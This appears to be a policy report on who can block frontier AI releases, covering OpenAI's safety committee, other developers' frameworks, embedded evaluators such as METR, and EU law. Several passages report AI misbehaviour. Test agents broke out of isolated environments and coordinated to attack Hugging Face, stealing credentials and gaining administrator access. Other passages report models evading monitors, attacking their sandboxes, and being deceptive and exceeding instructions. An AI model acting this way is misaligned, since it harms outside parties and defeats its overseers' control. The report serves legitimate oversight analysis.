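The framework also addresses the argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another company has released a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise. This is stricter than the usual argument because predicting a rival's release is not enough.

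### What California's attorney general obtained

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept control and the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, contains the clearest public statement of the committee's powers.

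The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all the board's meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

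The committee has close to unrestricted authority to block a release. Like a drug company's quality unit, it can refuse even when no test has failed, but only for reasons within its remit, in this case safety or security.

The agreement gives the committee a right to approve releases and a right to halt them. A release that needs approval can't go ahead until the committee grants it, while any other release goes ahead unless the committee halts it in time. The agreement doesn't specify which releases need approval in advance.

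On safety and security, the committee and the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. In the blocking rule, this reduces D, the loss from holding back a safe model. Suppose the harm from an unsafe release would be nine times D, so that the committee should block a model with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. If half of D is shareholders' losses, excluding them lowers the threshold to about 5%.

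A duty to the mission doesn't require directors to be as cautious as possible, because delaying a useful model also harms the public. Executives could go further and argue that revenue serves the mission by paying for safety research. The agreement doesn't specify how directors should treat this argument, which would let them consider much of the financial interest they are supposed to exclude.

### Secret terms and enforcement

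OpenAI has published neither the contract that creates the approval right nor the board resolution of September 15, 2024, which sets out the committee's authority. The attorney general was to receive the contract and any important changes to it, so the state can check its terms. The public has only the memorandum, which describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. Since OpenAI had not explained that practice in any detail, outsiders can learn little from the phrase.

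If OpenAI broke the agreement, the attorney general could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But the only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so an employee or customer who thought the company had ignored the committee would have no obvious way to enforce the agreement.

The committee's powers are easier to change than the memorandum. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require the attorney general's consent. An attorney general who objected would have to rely on the rest of the memorandum or find another legal ground.

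The nonprofit could enforce its own contract with the company, and it can remove the company's directors. However, by September 2026 every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public. Most of the nonprofit's directors would therefore have to act against themselves to discipline the company's board.

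OpenAI's history gives another reason to doubt that formal control is enough. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had an undisputed right to dismiss him, but he was back within days, after staff objected. Piedmont Exedra reports that one of the directors, the technology entrepreneur Natasha McCauley, resigned after his return.

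### Who controls the safety rules

In 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve the company's new framework for launching models. The 2025 framework doesn't give the committee that role. The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides as usual. The committee can demand more than the framework requires before a release, but it would then have to defend a stricter standard than the one staff had worked to.

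OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives the committee a similarly limited role. It explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the EU. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the framework, and the committee receives important ones "for oversight". The framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides about a release.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. The newer document applies mainly to models released outside the company and says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer rules are broader in some ways, because they include harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, and cover incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, well below the older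 framework's definition of severe harm.

The critics have a stronger case on enforcement. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the one to stop developing a Critical model until suitable safeguards exist, doesn't have the same legal force.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee affects releases is Kolter's testimony on May 12, 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, had sued over its conversion from a charity into a business. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that, on many other occasions, its requests for more data before a final review had held up a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

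Kolter gave this account under oath, and it is specific enough to show that the committee does more than listen to briefings. Holding out for more data is also a sensible way for part-time directors to use their power, as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal can.

But Kolter spoke of requests, which leaves open whether the company thought it could refuse. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its authority. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter much to them. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without knowing how long each delay lasted and what changed during it.

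A late release isn't evidence of the committee's influence either, because delays can have other causes. In June 2026, for instance, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

### Who cleared GPT-6 Astra

The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model with Critical cybersecurity ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company also expected to update the framework before it had such a model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might already have that level of ability.

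OpenAI had by then paused some training because of a separate security incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described tighter controls and promised to revise the framework. Ten days later, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on September 3, when the April 2025 version of the framework was still in force.

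Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have set in advance. OpenAI could reply that its August and September posts specified these safeguards before anyone outside the company could use the model. But people who write a standard after the model is finished already know what it can pass, and may be tempted to set the standard to match. Setting the standard earlier was meant to avoid that temptation.

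The decision also required judging whether Astra's better behaviour in tests made up for a weaker ability to detect bad behaviour. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

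Neither announcement identifies that person or mentions the committee. If the approval right works as the memorandum describes, the committee probably cleared the model. But OpenAI's statements that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient don't show whether Kolter's committee agreed, asked for changes or imposed conditions.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was deceptive and willing to exceed its instructions. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, attributes the decision to the company and does not mention the committee. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traces it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports that OpenAI itself chose not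 to release the model.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the final decision belonged to Altman or his designee. The committee may have seen the results or pressed for a delay, but these reports give no evidence that it made the decision. Altman also had public reasons to agree with the researchers. Stanciuc notes that he had joined other AI leaders that month in calling for slower development. If Altman and the safety staff agreed, nobody had to use a veto.

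The case does show why a right to go beyond preset thresholds could be useful. A model that misreports its own work may be no better at hacking or biology than the last one, so tests of those abilities could miss the problem. The framework calls for separate evidence about a model's behaviour once it reaches High ability in a tracked area, but someone still has to judge how much deception is acceptable.

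### Models that skipped an earlier safety board

Before the committee existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* described two attempts to release a model without the board's review.

In the first, Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that the model did not present a huge risk. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she was more concerned that the company should "set strong precedents" while the stakes were still low. In 2024, Microsoft denied to The New York Times that its Indian tests had used an OpenAI model, then withdrew the denial.

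The second dispute was about whether a model needed review at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board. Asked whether he had told the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, gives a matching account of GPT-4 Turbo, in which OpenAI's top lawyer had given no such clearance.

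Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Musk, who brought the case, runs another. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk planned to appeal. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati.

The 2025 agreement might not prevent either problem. The committee oversees the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates", which don't include Microsoft. The committee could refuse to let OpenAI hand over a model, but a partner that already has the model may be able to use it without the committee's approval. As for the second problem, the approval right applies to actions "relating to safety and security", and the public doesn't know who decides whether a release qualifies. If executives decide, they can still avoid the committee's review by classifying a model as routine.

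### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused serious harm before the company had released them. They were taking tests of hacking ability in computing environments meant to be isolated from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain assembled the following sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

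| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin using an improvised message board |
| June 27 | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to the hacking tests, but advise that stopping them "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| Mid-July | Agents carry out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in one weekend |
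| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The agents stole credentials from Hugging Face and copied several of its private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack. Its usual monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on these tests.

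A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because nobody was proposing to release anything. The committee's authority also covers model development, so it could in principle have ordered a stop in June. But staff who had seen the warning signs did not think a stop was necessary, and there is no public evidence that they told the committee. Like the FAA with MCAS, the directors may have had the power to intervene but no reason to think they should.

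OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. The company also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and tightened its controls. Under the new rules, the most serious monitoring alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the tests had been allowed to continue when there was doubt.

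Staff can use that kind of halt much faster than a committee of part-time directors could meet. OpenAI also introduced a behavioural test that can block a model's use inside the company. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. By November, the company was monitoring all internal use of models with access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

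The new controls still depend on employees whose managers want the research to continue. The committee could help by requiring reports of every serious alert, including those staff dismissed, and by checking a sample. OpenAI has not said whether the committee does this.

### Directors with two jobs and no known staff

Lopatto and Field reported from the trial that Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. These staff work for the company, and the committee relies on them for most of its evidence. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

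Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the nonprofit's oversight role. Still, part-time directors with no analysts are poorly placed to question 200 specialists. They can ask for another test, but may not know which one to ask for or whether the result is convincing.

Directors who sit on both boards learn about the company's plans early and can raise safety concerns when it sets budgets and launch dates. But the people who might vote to delay a model also share responsibility for the company's commercial success. The committee had four members in 2024, and the rule against sitting on the company's board applies only to the chair, Kolter. If the committee decides by majority, the other three could outvote him.

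The 2025 agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. By early September 2026, it had not done so. In July, it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website, which Not For Private Gain considers a possible conflict of interest. The agreement doesn't require the second nonprofit-only director to join the committee, so the appointment might not change the committee's votes.

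Much of the critics' case rests on what OpenAI has not disclosed. The committee may have advisers OpenAI has never mentioned, and it may have been closely involved in the Astra decisions. Not For Private Gain acknowledges this and rates several of OpenAI's commitments as "presumed compliant". It asked the company to use its first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026, to explain when the committee had delayed models, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack and what resources it had.

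Under the agreement, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably requires, free of charge, including access to the company's research and models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore have its own engineers to rerun safety tests and examine internal alerts, but the nonprofit's directors would have to insist on this, and most of them also sit on the company's board.

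## Other AI developers: internal sign-off and outside evaluators without a veto

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides on releases, but directors of the controlling nonprofit can block them. Few other AI developers have published rules that give anyone outside management a comparable right. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can publish much of what they find, but they can't stop a release.

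### Who approves a release

Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability and whether its safeguards were strong enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether to release the model. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need either body's consent.

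The Responsible Scaling Officer also received staff reports of violations and told the board about serious ones. The officer is the closest thing to an independent validator in Anthropic's management, but in October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone who helps build the models and owns part of the company doesn't meet the definition. The policy also didn't explain what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. The officer had a veto like an airline dispatcher's if a release needed approval from both, but could only advise if the chief executive could go ahead alone.

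The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of the business, as its trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock. The trustees elect a majority of the company's directors, so they can change who supervises the chief executive, but replacing directors would take too long to stop a single release. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent.

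Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes Risk Reports, which assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed. If the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve it.

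This puts an extra check on the argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway. The trustees have no shares that would rise in value if they accepted it. But the check applies only if managers acknowledge that they are relying on the argument. If they conclude that a model is safe enough regardless of what rivals do, this clause doesn't require the trust's approval. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, also has rules on how the company selects outside reviewers for its Risk Reports and what access they get.

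Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires an internal governance body to approve the safety case for a model that has reached a critical level of ability before its general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. If the body makes no decision, the model can't be generally released. The February 2025 version named three internal councils that might be involved, but didn't specify which would make the final decision.

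Microsoft's framework of February 2025 is clearer about who decides. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive a recommendation and make the final decision. The recommendation must include an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to discover everything the model could do. This gives them a reason to question tests that found no dangerous capabilities, but they work for the company that wants to sell the product.

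In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers but named nobody to approve a release. It relied more on preset test scores. For example, a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

| Developer and date of rules | Who approves a release | Who outside management can refuse |
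|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Management, with further approval for some decisions | Board and trust, if the decision rests partly on marginal risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An internal governance body | Nobody named |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named |
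| xAI, August 2025 | Nobody named | Nobody named |

A board can normally overrule its executives even if the safety framework doesn't give it that power, so directors at any of these companies could stop a release. But unless the rules require their approval, the release goes ahead if they do nothing.

### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tried to measure how much frontier safety frameworks commit companies to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

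Companies scored especially badly on having a dedicated executive risk officer, with a median of 0%. Anthropic scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored nothing for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who would make the final decision or have a veto.

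The low scores partly reflect SaferAI's choice of criteria, which come from a framework that several of its staff had proposed. AI companies have also had only a few years to develop practices that took nuclear plants decades. But a company that matched the highest score among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Companies can name a risk officer or involve auditors without a scientific breakthrough, so the immaturity of AI safety research is a poor excuse for the gaps in governance.

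The study's main limitation is that it scores companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company that routinely ignored its own framework could score well, and one with a strict but unpublished veto would get no credit for it. At OpenAI, for example, the clearest statement of the safety committee's powers is in an agreement with California's attorney general, not in the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues also focused more on whether a commitment was present than on its quality.

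The scores are already out of date for some companies. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and brought its board and trust into some decisions, and OpenAI has published a second framework. Both have also agreed to admit outside evaluators. Little of this makes clear who at a given company could block a model against the chief executive's wishes.

### What evaluators may see and publish

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing access inside an AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of these evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

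The negotiations were harder than the companies' promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), relying on unnamed sources, reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

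Outside evaluation carries a real risk of leaks. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reports two security incidents in 2026 on its *Updates* page. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an outside team with access to several companies' secrets is an obvious target.

Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's staff had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require some redactions, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done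 so and whether the missing material was important to a finding.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, are the most detailed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
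| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records |
| Publication | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess |
| Redaction | Company can remove sensitive information; METR can disclose this | Company can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
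| Say over release | None | None |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule restricting what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from employees' careless remarks, but an employee who tells Apollo about a hidden problem may achieve nothing unless records support the claim.

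METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to the developer's intentions) in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than evaluation. Transluce, a research nonprofit, is the fourth assessor. OpenAI can ask the assessors to delay publication and to redact confidential details.

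Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise, because selected access for an agreed project is narrower than an employee's access. Narrower access makes unexpected problems easier to miss. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during tests run without the company's usual monitors, and an evaluator limited to one training run might never have examined those tests.

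### What published reviews have changed

Even before METR had staff inside Anthropic, its published reviews could expose weaknesses in the company's safety claims. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

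METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release suggested it couldn't do such work. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. A validator with a veto but no evidence beyond the company's report might therefore have blocked a model that METR, with more evidence, considered safe in this respect.

METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report in response to the review, which therefore seems to have improved the company's account of its evidence. The review could not have affected the decision to release Opus 4.6, because customers had already been using the model for about three months.

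Anthropic had more control over a review published that October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could have vetoed the whole document. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit in this case, but when a company can veto publication, readers see only the reviews it allowed, so they can't learn from them how often it would suppress a negative one.

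METR had faced a similar limit in a pilot assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public information METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies had affected its process.

The newer terms had their first serious test on November 5, 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

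That reason is plausible, and the conflict is almost unavoidable on this subject, because details of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research are among the best evidence about the risk, and a rival could copy them. The right to disclose redactions has some value, because readers know they are relying on METR's judgement. But they can't check that judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

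On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models had been low as of July 15, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. An internal validator with blocking authority could have held back further releases until the company resolved that doubt. METR could only publish it, and did so 113 days after July 15, which is about the usual interval between major AI model releases.

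METR did evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, so its findings could in principle have influenced the companies' decisions. In separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, testers also found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside each company. A developer has good reason to fix such weaknesses even if the testers have no veto.

### When publicity could stop a release

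The prospect of a critical report might also deter a company from releasing a doubtful model. Suppose the company would gain G from the release and lose S if the criticism became public, because customers left, staff resigned or a regulator took an interest. If r is the probability that the criticism appears in time and in enough detail for people to act on it, the company does better to hold the model back when:

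rS > G

If S is three times G and r is one half, the company holds the model back. If redactions and delays reduce r to 0.3, it releases the model. A larger G can also lead it to release, so publicity is least likely to stop the models that a company most wants to sell. A validator with a veto can refuse however large G is, though the pressure to approve will usually increase as G does.

S also depends on who reads the evaluator's report. It may matter a great deal to an insurer or a government deciding whether to buy a model, but very little to someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday. And when every leading developer has a similar problem, customers have no better developer to switch to.

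### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners in its October announcement. Large American banks have government examiners who work on their premises for years, see internal documents and attend meetings. Embedded evaluators may do similar daily work, but their legal position is very different.

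| | Resident examiner at a national bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Federal law | An agreement with the company |
| Information | Can examine all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | Sees what the agreement allows |
| Obstruction | A crime, with up to five years in prison | METR can object or leave |
| Serious findings | The agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives | METR can publish them |
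| Publication | Examination reports are normally confidential | Expected, subject to redactions |

Only the agency, not an individual examiner, can shut down a trading desk. The agency usually has to prove its case if the bank contests an order, but it can act at once in an emergency. Fines for the worst violations can exceed $2 million a day. Bankers take an examiner's informal requests seriously because they know what the agency could do if they refused.

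Unlike bank examiners, METR can tell the public what it found. Bank supervisors keep their findings confidential, partly to avoid starting a run on a weak bank, so outsiders often learn only after the losses that examiners missed something. METR's terms are therefore better suited than an examiner's to informing people outside the company, but much less suited to making the company change course.

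Embedded examiners may not use the legal power they have. JPMorgan told the OCC about its breached risk limit and its new model in early 2012, and the examiners did not investigate. In the same year, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest, and the New York Fed denied this. A court dismissed her lawsuit because the standard she had applied was supervisory guidance, not a law or regulation, and it did not decide whose account was right. People who spend years inside a company can come to see its problems as its managers do, and METR's staff will face the same risk with less legal authority.

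### Access the company can withdraw

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. One reason is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, so METR's staff know they could lose access if they became too difficult. Gyges argues that Anthropic could instead have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR isn't independent of Anthropic. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. METR confirms on its website that it takes no cash from AI developers for its evaluations but accepts tokens, which amount to free use of their models. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient gave $10 million to another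 organisation, but Gyges acknowledges having no proof that Coefficient intended the money to end up with METR.

An accountant with close personal ties to a client would have to step aside, and it is fair to ask why AI evaluators should meet a lower standard. The free tokens are harder to avoid, because thorough testing requires heavy use of the model. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that it couldn't veto METR's reports. METR has criticised the company in public, which is some evidence against the charge that its staff are too friendly to be useful.

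The difference in size is a more lasting problem. METR had about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic had thousands. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can hire more people. But six evaluators can't follow everything a company of Anthropic's size does, so they have to choose what to examine.

The right to publish gives METR some protection against losing access. If Anthropic removed the evaluators after an unfavourable report, the removal would make news and embarrass a company that had invited them in as proof of its good intentions. That protection depends on people continuing to care, and it doesn't help if an evaluator quietly softens a report to avoid a dispute.

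The best case for embedding doesn't depend on METR being a regulator. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims. She says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. She concludes that evaluators should behave like scientists and publish as much evidence as they can.

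Cotra expects this to help other developers copy safety methods that work and to bring in outside scientists, who gain less from rapid progress than company employees do. Public evidence would also make it easier for readers to recognise a lenient evaluator. On this view, METR informs the people who do have power, such as directors, legislators and customers. That could help a board like Anthropic's or a committee like OpenAI's, which has authority over releases but few independent sources of technical information.

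Cotra's argument is only as strong as the published evidence. She thought METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack came close to the ideal, and that a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment of Anthropic couldn't do the same, because they couldn't see most of the evidence that had persuaded METR.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post that predates the embedding agreements, says that METR had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability. Much has changed since then, including the access METR gets, but it still cannot make a company act on its findings.

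Many evaluators want stronger terms than either company has offered. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18 with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly.
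- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, with redactions limited in time and purpose.
- Companies should not retaliate against them, and their funding should survive an unflattering report.
- Their access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

The signatories include people at METR and Transluce, who would benefit from better access and secure funding, but the conditions are sensible protections for anyone whose job is to criticise the company they are evaluating. The letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company would exclude some current evaluators. Anthropic's include Accenture, a consulting firm that formed a partnership with it in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses.

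None of the five conditions would give evaluators a say over release. The closest is a demand, within the condition on openness, for prompt and unfiltered communication with a company's board, which is a right to escalate. An evaluator who found a serious fault a week before a launch could tell the directors immediately, without waiting for a redacted report to appear, but the launch would go ahead unless the directors stopped it.

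## Laws and governments that can stop an AI release

Unlike embedded evaluators, a government could halt a release against a company's wishes, but only if a law gave it that power. By late 2026, EU officials could order a company to withdraw a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, such as GPT-6 or Claude). American states with AI safety laws had no comparable power. The US federal government had no law written to stop AI releases, though in June it used export controls to force two models offline.

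### When Europe requires an outside assessor

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems that serve as safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must establish that it meets requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Some providers can make that judgement themselves, but others need a certificate from a notified body, an outside assessor accredited by a national authority.

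The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which systems need one.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official technical standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

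For the second group, the procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A company that sells software that rejects job applicants therefore decides for itself whether the software complies. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the work.

Where a notified body is involved, it can examine the training and test data, demand more tests and run its own. If no other check settles whether the system meets the requirements, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. When the fault is in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

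A certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and five for a product. If the system later no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal. A certified system must be assessed again if it is substantially modified.

Providers of biometric systems normally choose and pay their notified body, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. If an ethics board refuses a trial, an American drug company can try another board. The EU AI Act makes it harder for providers to do the same with a refused system. A provider must declare that it hasn't filed the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. Neither rule prevents a provider from going to the most lenient assessor first.

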